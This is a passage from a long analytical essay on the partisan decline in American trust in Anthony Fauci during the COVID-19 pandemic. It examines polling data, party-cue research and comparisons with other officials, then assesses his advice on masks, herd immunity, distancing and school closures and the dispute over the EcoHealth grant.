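|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | KFF, trust on coronavirus | 77% | 80% | 3 |
| September 2020 | KFF, trust on coronavirus | 48% | 86% | 38 |
| December 2020 | KFF, trust on vaccines | 47% | – | – |
| April 2021 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, confidence on COVID-19 | 47% | 92% | 45 |
| May 2021 | Rasmussen Reports, favourable view | 32% | 79% | 47 |
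| January 2022 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, confidence on COVID-19 | 36% | 88% | 52 |
| April 2022 | KFF, trust on vaccines | 25% | – | – |

More than half of the Republican decline in the KFF figures, 29 points out of 52, came in the first five months, before there was a vaccine to argue about and while Fauci still worked for a Republican president. His rating then held steady until December, if one ignores the change of question, and fell another 22 points over the next sixteen months, nearly all of them under Joe Biden. The Democratic rise of six points in 2020 could be partly chance, but the Republican fall is too large for that. KFF's margin of error for Republicans was seven points in its 2022 survey, and margins for party groups in 2020 were probably similar.

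Comparable figures by party are scarce after 2022, but the Annenberg centre kept polling the public as a whole. Its *ASAPH W30 Confidence in Federal Health Officials Items* (2026) shows that overall confidence in Fauci fell from 71 per cent in April 2021 to 63 per cent in January 2023. The centre then changed the question's wording from COVID-19 to public health in general, and confidence was 60 per cent that October. It stayed between 54 and 58 per cent from early 2025 until April 2026, then fell to 50 per cent in August 2026. Between April 2021 and August 2026, the share who were very confident in Fauci fell from 41 to 24 per cent, while the share who were not at all confident rose from 12 to 30 per cent.

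The August survey began six days after a Senate hearing at which Fauci declined to answer questions. Medical Economics' *Americans still trust Fauci more than Kennedy on public health* (2026) notes that the survey was the first since October 2023 in which as many people lacked confidence in him as had confidence in him. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) published the result only for the whole population, so the five-point drop in confidence since April could have come from Republicans, independents or even Democrats.

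The Angus Reid Institute, a Canadian pollster, did report on part of the Republican electorate that month. In its *Americans more likely to trust Fauci than RFK Jr* (2026), 89 per cent of Republicans who identify with Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement thought the criticism of Fauci fair, and 64 per cent thought he had not acted in good faith during the pandemic. These people are the most committed part of the party, so their answers don't extend the series in the table. But they do separate views of the criticism from views of Fauci's intentions, which the other polls combine. At least a quarter of the group (89 minus 64) thought the criticism fair without saying that Fauci had acted in bad faith. Among all Americans, 49 per cent believed his advice was well-intentioned, while 36 per cent called the criticism unfair.

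### How much of the fall was personal

Republicans lost trust in many scientists and health officials during the pandemic, so part of their loss of trust in Fauci may have had little to do with him. One way to estimate how much was specific to him is to subtract the decline in trust in a comparable person or body, but the result depends heavily on which one is chosen.

The Pew Research Center asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. In *Americans' Trust in Scientists, Positive Views of Science Continue to Decline* (2023), it reported that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 14 per cent in April 2020 to 38 per cent in October 2023, with much of the change in the first two years. KFF asks specifically about the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves vaccines, and this allows a closer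 comparison.

| Compared with | Fall in Republican trust in Fauci | Loss of trust in the other | Left over for Fauci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists in general (Pew, 2020 to 2023) | 77 − 25 = 52 | 38 − 14 = 24 | 28 |
| CDC (KFF, April 2020 to April 2022) | 77 − 25 = 52 | 90 − 41 = 49 | 3 |
| FDA (KFF, December 2020 to April 2022) | 47 − 25 = 22 | 62 − 43 = 19 | 3 |

More than half of the drop in trust in Fauci appears specific to him when compared with the drop for scientists in general, but almost none does when compared with the drop for the two agencies, and that three-point difference is well within the margin of error. Republicans probably lost trust in federal health authorities as a group, of which Fauci was the best-known member, and to a lesser degree in scientists at large.

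These calculations are rough because Pew asked about scientists' motives, KFF asked about the reliability of information, and the periods differ. Fauci also started 13 points below the CDC, so he lost about two-thirds of the Republicans who had trusted him, while the CDC lost a little over half. Attacks on Fauci may also have lowered trust in science and the CDC, since many people saw him as the face of both. If so, the subtraction removes some of the damage it is supposed to measure.

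People still trusted doctors they knew personally. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 39 per cent of heavier users of conservative media such as Fox News had confidence in Fauci in January 2022, while 88 per cent had confidence in their own primary health care provider. A patient can judge a family doctor's motives from years of appointments, but almost nobody had met Fauci, and most people got their idea of him from television and politicians.

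### How party cues work

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders or media about what supporters should think of a person or policy. Most voters have neither the time nor the training to check a claim about viral transmission, so they look at who is making it and what the politicians they already trust think of that person. This shortcut can be sensible, but it misleads voters when those politicians dislike the person for reasons unrelated to the claim.

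The political scientist John Zaller set out the standard account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). The more closely people follow politics, the more political messages they come across, and they tend to reject those they recognise as coming from the other side. While leaders of both parties send the same message, well-informed people in both parties move towards it. Once the leaders disagree, well-informed people divide by party, because they are the ones who notice the disagreement and know which side is theirs.

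On this account, Fauci should have had broad support while he and Trump appeared together and seemed to agree, and should have lost Republicans as the two began to disagree in public. The dates of their disagreements fit that prediction. On 20 March 2020, Fauci described the evidence for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump was promoting, as anecdotal, and Trump responded that he was a fan of it. On 12 April, after Fauci had told CNN that earlier restrictions could have saved lives, Trump retweeted a post containing the hashtag "FireFauci". The next day, the White House said Trump was not dismissing him. In May, Trump called Fauci's caution about reopening schools unacceptable.

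The dispute became more open in the summer. Trump told Fox News on 9 July that Fauci was a nice man who had made a lot of mistakes, and that weekend White House officials gave reporters a list of Fauci's statements that they considered wrong. On 28 July Trump wondered aloud why Fauci had a high approval rating when he did not. KFF began interviewing for its September poll a month later. In October Trump told campaign staff on a call that people were tired of hearing "Fauci and all these idiots".

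KFF linked the Republican decline to these public disagreements. The timing supports that, but much else happened between April and September, including months of business closures and a summer wave of infections. Trump's campaign still made use of Fauci that October, running an advertisement with a clip in which he seemed to praise the president. Fauci objected that the advertisement took his words out of context.

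Democrats also received cues. In the spring of 2020, a bakery in Rochester, New York, sold doughnuts with Fauci's face on them, a museum in Milwaukee sold a bobblehead doll of him, and Brad Pitt played him on the comedy programme *Saturday Night Live*. Much of this was ordinary affection for a calm man at a frightening time, but it became explicitly partisan as the election approached. When a crowd at a Trump rally in Florida chanted "Fire Fauci" in the early hours of 2 November, Trump hinted that he might do so after the election. Later that day, Biden told his supporters that he would hire Fauci and fire Trump. After winning the election, Biden made Fauci his chief medical adviser.

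Democrats who trusted Fauci more because he had contradicted Trump were using the same shortcut as Republicans who trusted him less for that reason. Neither group had learned anything new about his knowledge of viruses. The enthusiasm of Democrats, who put Fauci on yard signs, also made it easy for Republicans to take him for a Democratic politician. Trump kept distancing himself from Fauci after leaving office. In a May 2021 Newsmax interview quoted by Rasmussen Reports, he said that he had got along with Fauci "pretty well" but usually did the opposite of what Fauci wanted.

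Conservative media were harsher. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a Fox News viewer would have seen Fauci compared to both the Nazi doctor Josef Mengele and Benito Mussolini on a single night in November 2021. The center's January 2022 survey found that 85 per cent of heavier users of mainstream news had confidence in Fauci, more than double the share among heavier users of conservative outlets such as Fox News. People choose their news partly to suit their opinions, so the broadcasts alone cannot explain this difference. Heavier users of the most conservative sources, such as One America News, also had slightly more confidence in Fauci (46 per cent) than the Fox News group did. One would expect the reverse if exposure to attacks fully explained people's confidence in him.

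### What the experiments show

Researchers can use experiments to separate the effect of a cue from everything else that changed in 2020, which they cannot do with polls. In an experiment, they keep the message the same and vary only the person or party attached to it.

*Party over Policy* (2003), a classic study by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, gave liberal and conservative students a description of either a generous or a strict welfare programme. When the description mentioned no party, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party backed the programme, they followed their party, even when that meant liberals supporting harsh cuts and conservatives supporting lavish benefits. The students believed they had judged the programme on its content.

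Party loyalty can also distort judgements of skill. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland, Loh and colleagues (2019) paid participants to sort geometric shapes accurately into categories, a task with no political content. Participants could learn how well several other people sorted the shapes and what those people thought about politics, and then chose whose advice to take. They wrongly came to believe that people who shared their politics were better at sorting shapes, and they sought and followed those people's advice. Trust in an expert's competence should be less vulnerable to party loyalty than other kinds of trust, because anyone can check a forecast against what happened. But if people misjudge skill at sorting shapes after seeing the scores, a good forecasting record will not protect an expert whom they have come to regard as a political opponent.

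Democrats and Republicans in Congress sent conflicting messages about COVID-19 from the start. In *Elusive consensus* (2020), Green, Edgerton, Naftel and colleagues analysed some 30,000 tweets that members posted about the disease between January and March 2020. They measured polarization by how reliably a computer could tell a member's party from the text and date of a tweet. Democrats wrote about the crisis more often and stressed public health and workers, while Republicans gave more space to China and to businesses. The difference peaked in mid-February, before most Americans had thought much about the virus. The study cannot show how many voters absorbed these messages. But it does suggest that the parties' messages already differed while Republicans still trusted Fauci, and so that division in Congress was not enough to cost him that trust.

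Before the 2020 election, Bokemper, Huber, Gerber and colleagues asked Americans about a hypothetical vaccine, varying when the government approved it and whether public figures such as Fauci and Trump endorsed it (*Timing of COVID-19 vaccine approval and endorsement by public figures*, 2021). Fauci's endorsement raised people's confidence in the vaccine and their willingness to take it in every partisan group, while the effect of Trump's depended on the respondent's party. So even after Trump's attacks, Fauci could still persuade Republicans on average. That may be partly because nearly half of them still trusted him in September, and because the survey attached his name to a vaccine that a Republican administration had sped along, without mentioning any conflict with Trump.

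A later experiment found that Republicans responded to their own leaders. Pink, Chu, Druckman and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans for *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*. Those who saw Republican politicians endorse the vaccine reported vaccination intentions 7 per cent higher than those who saw Democrats endorse it, and 5.7 per cent higher than a control group who saw neither. These are modest effects on stated intentions after a single exposure, whereas Republican voters in 2020 heard Trump's opinion of Fauci many times.

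The broadest test was *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies across countries* (2022), in which Flores, Cole, Dickert and colleagues asked 12,955 people in seven countries about pandemic policies and varied who had proposed them. The countries included Brazil, Italy, South Korea and the United States. In each country, people supported a policy more when their own side's politicians proposed it than when the other side's did. Policies proposed by non-partisan experts, or jointly by the main parties, had wider support. Experts therefore start with an advantage over politicians, but can lose it if they come to seem partisan.

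### Gates and the World Health Organization

There is much less evidence on Gates. In 2019 YouGov surveyed more than 42,000 people in 41 countries and ranked him the most admired man in the world. Barack Obama overtook him in 2020, and Gates came second that year and the next. The ranking counts admirers worldwide and takes little account of how many people detest a person, so Gates could stay near the top while a large minority of Americans came to fear him.

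No regular American poll seems to have included the same question about Gates, with results by party, before and after the pandemic began. The best substitute is the microchip survey, which shows a partisan gap in May 2020 but has no earlier reading to show how far Republican opinion had moved. There appears to be no national polling series on Osterholm, so polls can't show whether trust in him split by party.

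Gates had a public dispute with Trump just before the survey. At the end of March 2020 he called for a shutdown in every state in *The Washington Post*, which implied that the federal response was too weak. On 14 April Trump announced that he was halting American funding for the WHO, which he accused of mishandling the outbreak and favouring China. Gates wrote on Twitter the next day that doing so during a health crisis was "as dangerous as it sounds". His foundation was one of the WHO's largest donors, so critics could present his objection as self-interest.

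The hostility began before the quarrel, however. Earlier in April, the Fox News presenter Laura Ingraham had linked Gates's remarks on digital certificates to a supposed dream of tracking Americans. Roger Stone, a longtime adviser to Trump, had raised the microchip idea on the radio on 13 April, the day before the funding announcement. Conservative commentators gave the first cues, and the argument over the WHO then gave Republicans less drawn to conspiracy theories another reason to see Gates as an opponent.

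### Did people judge the policies first?

Another serious explanation, besides party cues, is that Republicans may have decided that closing schools and businesses was wrong, and then lost trust in the man who defended those policies. In that case, Trump's attacks would have followed his voters' opinions as much as led them. There is good evidence that voters pay attention to what a policy contains. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), the political scientist John Bullock gave people both party positions and a detailed account of a policy, and found that the details generally affected their views at least as much as the party positions did. The students in Cohen's study had less reason to think about a policy's details than someone whose restaurant had just closed.

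Deborah Birx's ratings count against this explanation. Birx coordinated the White House coronavirus task force, on which Fauci also sat, and she helped design and present the same restrictions in the spring of 2020. In September, KFF found that 70 per cent of Republicans trusted her, compared with 48 per cent for Fauci. Among Democrats, 44 per cent trusted her and 86 per cent trusted him. If voters' trust had depended on the policies, the two doctors should have had similar ratings. They differed mainly in how close they seemed to Trump. Birx had praised him in public, and in August the Democratic Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, had said she had no confidence in Birx. Trump also criticised Birx that month, but only briefly, and most Republicans seem not to have held it against her.

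The early timing supports the same conclusion. In April 2020, when restrictions were at their tightest across most of the country, 77 per cent of Republicans trusted Fauci. A defender of the rival account can fairly answer that people put up with an emergency measure for a few weeks and resent it after a few months. Nor does a difference between the parties prove that anyone took a cue, because Republicans may care more about personal liberty and keeping businesses open, and so could judge the same facts differently from Democrats without any prompting.

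The decline in trust in the CDC is hard to explain by cues alone. Republican trust in the agency fell by 30 points between April and September 2020, as much as trust in Fauci, although Trump had appointed its director. Trump had attacked the agency's guidelines on reopening schools in July, so cues could still have contributed, but he had not made an enemy of the agency as he had of Fauci. Some of the decline probably came from dislike of the advice itself. Cues also had limited effect when supporters had already made up their minds. When Trump recommended the vaccines at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, part of the crowd booed him.

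Republicans regained control of the health agencies in 2025, which reversed the parties' positions. Trump's new health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had called the CDC "a cesspool of corruption", and in June 2025 he dismissed all 17 members of its vaccine advisory committee. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025), between 87 and 94 per cent of Democrats were confident in the CDC, the FDA and the National Institutes of Health until September 2024, but only 65 to 70 per cent were by August 2025. The de Beaumont Foundation (2026) asked about trust in the CDC's health recommendations and found that it fell from 92 to 34 per cent among Democrats within a year and rose from 63 to 67 per cent among Republicans.

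Democrats, then, were no more loyal to a health agency than Republicans had been once the other party ran it. Here too the policies changed along with the party in charge, so a Democrat who stopped trusting the CDC's vaccine advice may have been reacting to the advice itself. The slow recovery in Republican trust is more informative. KFF's *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* traces a fall from 90 per cent in March 2020 to 40 per cent in September 2023, with only a partial recovery after Trump's election victory. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Republican gains in confidence in the CDC and FDA were about a quarter the size of Democratic losses. If party control were all that mattered, Republican trust should have recovered about as fast as Democratic trust fell. The slower recovery suggests that a party's leaders can destroy trust more easily than they can rebuild it.

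Both explanations are needed. Cues best explain the contrast between Fauci and Birx and the speed of the split in 2020. Resentment of the policies helps explain why the CDC lost trust too, and why Republican distrust continued after the quarrel that had encouraged it.

### Christian Drosten in Germany

Germany offers a comparison with a different party system. Its closest equivalent to Fauci as a public expert was Christian Drosten, the head of virology at the Charité hospital in Berlin, who had helped identify the SARS virus in 2003. From February 2020 he explained the new coronavirus in a popular public radio podcast, and he also advised the federal government. Unlike Fauci, he did not run a government agency, and he was less known for warnings before the pandemic.

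Angela Merkel governed in coalition with the Social Democrats, her party's traditional rivals, so the two largest parties shared responsibility for the restrictions. The Greens, in opposition, broadly supported the restrictions. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) first demanded tougher action against the virus, then turned against the lockdown during the spring. No German head of government attacked Drosten. His most prominent critic was the tabloid *Bild*, which in May 2020 accused him of serious errors in a study of how much virus infected children carry, after giving him an hour to respond.

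He still became a hate figure for some Germans, which suggests that a leading expert can face hostility even without a two-party system or a hostile president. In April 2020, before the *Bild* story, he told *The Guardian* that he was receiving death threats and that many people saw him as the man crippling the economy.

The early protesters had voted for a range of parties. The sociologists Oliver Nachtwey, Robert Schäfer and Nadine Frei surveyed more than 1,000 participants in protests against the restrictions for *Politische Soziologie der Corona-Proteste* (2020). Among those who had voted in the 2017 German federal election, 23 per cent had chosen the Greens, 18 per cent the Left and 15 per cent the AfD. At the next election, 27 per cent intended to vote AfD and hardly any Green. The researchers recruited through protest groups on the messaging service Telegram, so the sample does not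 represent all protesters. But the respondents do seem to fit the rival explanation, that people rejected the measures first and then moved to a party that agreed with them.

Trust in science rose among Germans overall. The *Wissenschaftsbarometer*, a regular national survey, found that 46 per cent trusted science and research in 2019, 73 per cent in April 2020 and 60 per cent that November. No published series seems to track trust in Drosten himself by party. Germany also had far fewer deaths than the United States in the first wave, which may have made its experts look better. The comparison tentatively suggests that angry people will turn on a prominent expert in either system, but that only a major party's leader can turn nearly half the electorate against him.

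## Errors, costs and conflicts of interest once warners shaped the response

Drosten's critics blamed him for closed shops and lost work. Scientists could not have faced that charge before 2020, when warners were asking for preparation, which costs the public so little that few people notice. The flu vaccine programme that Osterholm and Olshaker wanted would have cost $1 billion a year, or about $3 per American. In April 2020 alone, American employers shed about 20 million jobs. Anyone who had helped shape the restrictions, or who defended them on television, risked being partly blamed for losses on that scale.

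Fauci became a presidential adviser during the emergency, and Gates's foundation became one of the main private funders of the vaccines. Their warnings were weak evidence of how well they would do in these roles. For example, nobody knew in March 2020 how the virus spread among children or how much a lost term harmed them, and an adviser needed to know both to judge how long schools should stay shut. Fauci, who was best known for his work on HIV, later told congressional investigators that he had "very little" connection with coronavirus research before the pandemic, apart from a short period during the SARS outbreak.

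He said this in January 2024, when a subcommittee of the House of Representatives questioned him in private for two days. The House Oversight Committee's *Fauci Part 2 Transcript* (2024) covers the second day. Republican staff then published the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *Key Takeaways of Dr. Anthony Fauci’s Transcribed Interview* (2024), and Democratic staff published a report for the U.S. House of Representatives (2024). Each account suited its party's side, but both quote him at length, so readers can compare their conclusions with his words.

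### Adviser and decision-maker

Mitch Benzine, who led much of the questioning for the Republicans, asked whether health officials should take into account how practical their recommendations are. Fauci said no. He thought officials should be sensitive to the harm a measure might do, but that their job was to explain what the measure meant for public health, and that the "deciders" should then weigh that against the economy and everything else. Francis Collins, who had been Fauci's superior as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), was more critical of this outlook, saying in 2023 that health officials had attached infinite value to saving a life and none to disrupted lives or missed schooling.

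Fauci's division of labour is reasonable in principle, but it is hard to maintain when the public trusts the adviser more than the politicians he advises. A governor who reopened businesses against Fauci's advice had to explain why, so the advice carried some of the force of a decision. Fauci also defended health agencies' authority to make binding rules. After a federal judge in Florida struck down the mask requirement for planes and trains in 2022, he said it was a matter for the CDC and "should not have been a court issue". He also did not keep strictly to his own division of labour. He told Benzine that making schools wait for new ventilation would have been foolish, because the requirement would have been almost impossible to meet.

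### Masks

On 8 March 2020, Fauci told CBS's *60 Minutes* that Americans had no reason to walk around in masks at that point. On 3 April the CDC advised people to wear cloth face coverings in public, and Fauci became a prominent supporter of masks.

He gave the investigators three reasons for his early advice. Health workers were short of masks, and a rush by the public would have made the shortage worse. There was no good evidence that masks worked outside hospitals. And he had not yet understood that people without symptoms caused 50 to 60 per cent of transmission. He said he changed his mind when all three reasons turned out to be wrong, and pointed out that the CDC and the surgeon general had given the same early advice under Trump.

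The third reason is a good one, because if only ill people spread the virus, a mask seems pointless in a room where nobody is ill. The first reason caused most of the trouble. In June 2020 Fauci told the financial news site TheStreet that health officials had been worried about supplies, and critics concluded that he had lied about masks in March to save them for hospitals. But in a private email in February 2020, he had told Sylvia Burwell, a former health secretary, that the typical drugstore mask was "not really effective in keeping out virus", which was small enough to pass through the material. This suggests that he believed what he told the public, although he also had a reason for wanting people to believe it.

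Fauci's later explanations were less convincing. Benzine pointed out that neither the weave of the cloth nor the size of the virus had changed since February 2020. Fauci replied that he had been referring to masks that fitted badly and were open at the sides, but that is not what he had written to Burwell. He also said that health workers turned out not to be short of masks. Debbie Dingell, a Democratic congresswoman from Michigan, disputed this, recalling nurses who had reused masks or put them in microwave ovens. Later in the same interview, Fauci said that health officials in several cities had kept telling him they did not have enough protective equipment.

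He also overcorrected in July 2020, when he told the magazine *InStyle* that cloth and homemade masks were as good as surgical ones. In 2024 he ranked cloth masks last of four types, behind surgical masks and the closer-fitting KN95 and N95, and could not explain his earlier remark.

The best trials support a more modest claim than either of Fauci's positions. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong, Styczynski and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of mask promotion in randomly chosen villages in Bangladesh. Those villages had about 9 per cent fewer symptomatic infections confirmed by blood test than the other villages, and the results were clearer for surgical masks than for cloth ones. A review of trials by Jefferson, Dooley, Ferroni and colleagues (2023) for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that promoting masks probably made little or no difference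 to respiratory infections. Cochrane's editor-in-chief later said the results were inconclusive. Fauci argued that many such studies fail because people wear masks badly or only some of the time. That is a fair defence of masks but a weaker defence of a mandate, because a mandate's benefit depends on how people wear them.

Masks were harder to justify for children, who were less likely to become seriously ill. Benzine noted that the WHO recommended against masks for children under five, whereas American advice covered children from the age of two. Fauci said that, to his knowledge, nobody had compared the benefits of masking children with the possible harm. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's Republican staff wrote that he did not recall any evidence for masking children, but his full answer was that he might have reviewed some and did not specifically remember doing so.

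In Nieman Reports' *You've Got to Evolve with the Science*, Fauci said he was astounded when people took changes in the advice on masks and distancing for flip-flopping. He said that science corrects itself, which answers critics who think an expert should never change his mind. But he could have said in March 2020 that the evidence was thin, that hospitals needed the masks and that the advice might change, which would have given people less reason to feel misled in April.

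### The herd-immunity estimate

In the case of herd immunity, Fauci himself said that he had adjusted what he told the public. A population reaches herd immunity when so many people are immune that each infected person passes the virus to fewer than one other on average, so that outbreaks die out. In the simplest model the threshold is

share who must be immune = 1 − 1 ÷ R₀

where R₀ is the number of people one case would infect if nobody were immune. If R₀ is 3, two in three people must be immune. If it is 4 the share is 75 per cent, and if it is 6 it is 83 per cent. When a vaccine blocks only part of transmission, the share who need to be vaccinated is higher still.

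For much of 2020 Fauci said that herd immunity would require 60 to 70 per cent of people to be immune, and late in the year he raised the figure in stages to as much as 85 per cent. Donald McNeil of *The New York Times* asked him why, and published the answer on 24 December 2020 in *How Much Herd Immunity Is Enough?*. Fauci said he had given a figure of 70 to 75 per cent when polls showed that only about half of Americans were willing to take a vaccine. When newer surveys showed 60 per cent or more, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit". He added that nobody knew the true figure, but that it was probably between 70 and 90 per cent.

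Fauci's figures were all scientifically defensible, because estimates of R₀ varied and the herd immunity threshold is sensitive to it. But the formula for the threshold does not include Americans' willingness to be vaccinated, and Fauci had let his guess about what people were ready to hear influence a number that he presented as a scientific estimate. On CNN three days later, he defended the range as a rough estimate that drew on experience with measles, and said that moving from 75 to 85 per cent was not a big leap. This was true, but it didn't address the objection to his reason for raising the figure.

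Neither figure proved a useful target. Herd immunity against a virus with an R₀ of 5 requires blocking 80 per cent of transmission, so a vaccine that prevents 70 per cent cannot produce it even if everyone is vaccinated. The later variants also spread more easily, and protection against infection faded within months.

Fauci had to defend a similar overstatement about the vaccines. In May 2021 he said that a vaccinated person became "a dead end to the virus". He told the investigators that this was correct for the variants circulating at the time. Protection against infection later declined, he said, especially once Omicron appeared, but protection against severe illness stayed strong. The early data did show substantial protection against infection, but "dead end" suggests complete protection, and the trials had covered only a few months.

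### Six feet

The six-foot distancing rule affected almost every shop, office and classroom in the United States. When Benzine's colleagues asked where it came from, Fauci said it "sort of just appeared" and that he recalled no discussion of whether the distance should be five feet or six. He knew of no studies that supported six feet, and thought one would be very hard to do. He called the rule an "empiric" decision that was not based on data.

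At a public hearing in June 2024, according to Rev's *Dr. Fauci Testifies on Federal Response to COVID-19 Pandemic*, a subcommittee member called the six-foot distance arbitrary and said the rule had shut down schools and businesses. Fauci replied that the rule had come from the CDC and had little to do with him. The Independent's *Marjorie Taylor Greene says Fauci should be jailed* quotes him explaining that by "no science behind it" he had meant only that no trial had compared six feet with three or ten.

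Some scientific evidence supported keeping apart, but it could not justify one particular distance. Jones, Qureshi, Temple and colleagues (2020) explained in the *British Medical Journal* that the idea of a safe distance of one to two metres goes back to nineteenth-century work on the droplets people produce when they speak or cough. They considered fixed distances an oversimplification, because a virus can travel further in a crowded, badly ventilated room than in the open air.

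The required distance greatly affected how many pupils a classroom could hold. If desks stand on a square grid, each pupil needs 36 square feet at six feet apart and nine at three feet, so halving the distance makes room for up to four times as many children. The WHO recommended at least one metre, a little over three feet. In March 2021 the CDC reduced the distance to three feet for most classrooms where everyone wore masks. That month van den Berg, Schechter-Perkins, Jack and colleagues (2021) reported that infection rates were similar in Massachusetts school districts that required three feet and those that required six. Districts chose their own rules, so other differences between them may have affected the result, but it still suggests that the stricter rule kept many children at home for little benefit.

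Fauci's critics were right that little evidence supported the number. They had less reason to blame him for it, since another agency had set it. But he had repeated the rule for months without telling the public how weak the evidence was.

### School closures

Fauci thought closing schools was right in the spring of 2020, when New York's hospitals were nearly overwhelmed and nobody knew how much children spread the virus. He took part in discussions of the national pause that began that March. But he told the investigators that "Fauci did not close the schools." He had no power to close them, and state and local authorities made most of the decisions to close and reopen.

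It is harder to judge whether Fauci did enough to reopen schools. He said that he must have called for them to open "as quickly and as safely as possible" 500 times on television. As Benzine observed, everyone had a different idea of what "safely" meant. For Fauci it included better ventilation, some distancing and, once there were vaccines, vaccinated adults around the children. He did not recall calling vaccination or masks a prerequisite. School boards that wanted to wait and parents who wanted schools open could both quote him in support.

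On 29 November 2020, Fauci said on the ABC programme *This Week* that spread among and from children was not very big at all, and that the default should be to keep them in school or get them back there. Two days later he wrote in his diary that Scott Atlas, a Trump adviser whom he considered wrong on almost everything, was right that schoolchildren were not driving the outbreak. Rational Ground's *646 Covid FOIA Receipts*, a newsletter hostile to Fauci, presents the diary line as proof that he knew more than he admitted. It describes the line as a concession that stayed private for almost six years, although he had already said much the same on television.

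The school closures harmed children's learning. In the US government's long-running national tests, the average score of nine-year-olds fell by five points in reading and seven in mathematics between 2020 and 2022. It was the first fall in mathematics since the tests began in the 1970s. Pupils whose schools stayed remote for longer generally lost more ground, though illness and lost family income also contributed. According to figures that Democratic staff put to Fauci, only 46 per cent of pupils up to middle school were learning in person when Biden took office, almost a year after the first closures.

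### The grant to EcoHealth Alliance

The dispute over the origin of the virus concerned Fauci's interests as well as his judgement. In 2014 his institute, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), awarded a grant to study bat coronaviruses to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit led by the zoologist Peter Daszak. EcoHealth passed on about $600,000 over five years to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a laboratory in the city where COVID-19 first appeared.

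In some of the work in Wuhan, researchers made hybrid viruses by giving a known bat coronavirus the spike protein of a newly discovered one. They then infected mice that carried the human version of the receptor the virus uses to enter cells. In one experiment, mice infected with a hybrid became sicker than mice infected with the original virus. NIH's deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, told Congress in October 2021 that the researchers had not intended this result and that EcoHealth had failed to report it promptly. EcoHealth disputed the second claim.

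Whether this was gain-of-function research depends on the definition. Democratic staff of the U.S. House of Representatives counted three definitions in use during the investigation.

| Definition | What it covers | Did the Wuhan work count? |
|---|---|---|
| General scientific sense | Any change that gives an organism a new or stronger activity | Yes, according to Tabak in May 2024 |
| Federal funding pause, 2014 to 2017 | Work reasonably expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals | No, according to NIAID staff in 2016 |
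| Federal framework of 2017, known as P3CO | Work reasonably expected to make a potential pandemic pathogen more harmful or more transmissible in humans | No, according to NIAID staff in 2018 |

The general definition is too broad for regulation. Fauci agreed that it would cover altering bacteria to detect tumours, and even making flu vaccine. The two official definitions are narrower and depend on what people could reasonably expect before an experiment, so a surprising result does not by itself break the rules. Surprise should be a weaker defence after the first such result, because researchers who have seen one hybrid make mice sicker have reason to expect the same from the next.

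Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, thinks the NIAID staff were wrong. In Blaze Media's *Fauci's pardon isn't dated to 2014 by accident* (2026), he says the pause "most definitely covered" the work and that Fauci approved the grant and violated the policy. His reading of the pause deserves to be taken seriously, because the hybrids were related to SARS and the tests were meant to find out how dangerous such viruses might be. His claim about Fauci's personal role is weaker. Fauci said that he did not approve grants individually, that his institute had 2,000 to 3,000 at a time, and that staff several levels below him had reviewed this one. He didn't recall knowing of it before the pandemic.

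On 11 May 2021, Fauci told Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky, that NIH "has not ever and does not now fund gain-of-function research" at the Wuhan institute. Paul accused him of lying to Congress and twice referred him to the Justice Department. Fauci replied that he had meant the P3CO definition of the term, the official one at the time.

The House Democrats concluded that a reasonably attentive listener would have understood that Fauci was using the official definition of gain-of-function research, but their own evidence suggests otherwise. Fauci mentioned P3CO at the May hearing in an answer to a different senator, about the committees that oversee such research. The clearest explanation they quote came six months later, in November, when he called gain-of-function "a very nebulous term" and referred Paul to the stricter definition. His statement in May was defensible under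 the official definition but misleading to anyone who understood the term in its ordinary sense. To prove that Fauci lied, Paul would need to show that Fauci knew the statement was false in the sense he intended. The decisions Fauci's staff made in 2016 and 2018 are good evidence that he did not.

His answer also covered only NIH-funded work. Fauci told the investigators he had no way of knowing what else went on in Wuhan. The viruses described in research published under the grant are too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, to be its ancestors. But the Wuhan institute has withheld its laboratory notebooks, and the House Democrats accept that the analysis is incomplete without them. EcoHealth also supervised the work poorly. It submitted its fifth annual report nearly two years late, and the Biden administration's health department barred it from federal funding.

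### Fauci's interest in the answer

Fauci headed an institute that had funded the Wuhan laboratory, so he had a personal stake in the question of where the virus came from. A laboratory accident would have damaged his institute's reputation, even if its grant had nothing to do with the accident.

On 1 February 2020 Fauci joined a conference call with virologists, some of whom suspected that the virus was engineered. Several of them then wrote *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2* (Andersen and colleagues, 2020), which argued that the virus was not engineered and that a laboratory origin was implausible. Republicans have accused Fauci and Collins of commissioning the paper to protect themselves, and Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman, suggested that they had rewarded its authors with a $9 million grant. The authors who testified said that Fauci had not influenced the paper and that Jeremy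 Farrar, the head of a British medical charity, had guided it. Fauci also emailed Farrar on the day of the call that if the experts found signs of deliberate manipulation, somebody should alert the authorities, which counts against a cover-up.

That April, Collins asked by email whether NIH could help "put down this very destructive conspiracy", meaning a report that the outbreak had begun in a laboratory. Fauci advised him to do nothing because it was "a shiny object" that would go away. The same week, Fauci cited the paper at a White House briefing as the work of highly qualified virologists, but did not mention that he had been on the call or had received drafts. Whether or not the paper was right, he failed to disclose an interest.

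When the investigators asked whether scientists with ties to Wuhan should have declared those ties, he declined to judge Daszak and said that the culture of science would normally stop such interests from distorting a discussion. This offers the public little reassurance, because they cannot follow the discussion and have to rely on the declarations. He added that he favoured transparency.

### The records released in 2026

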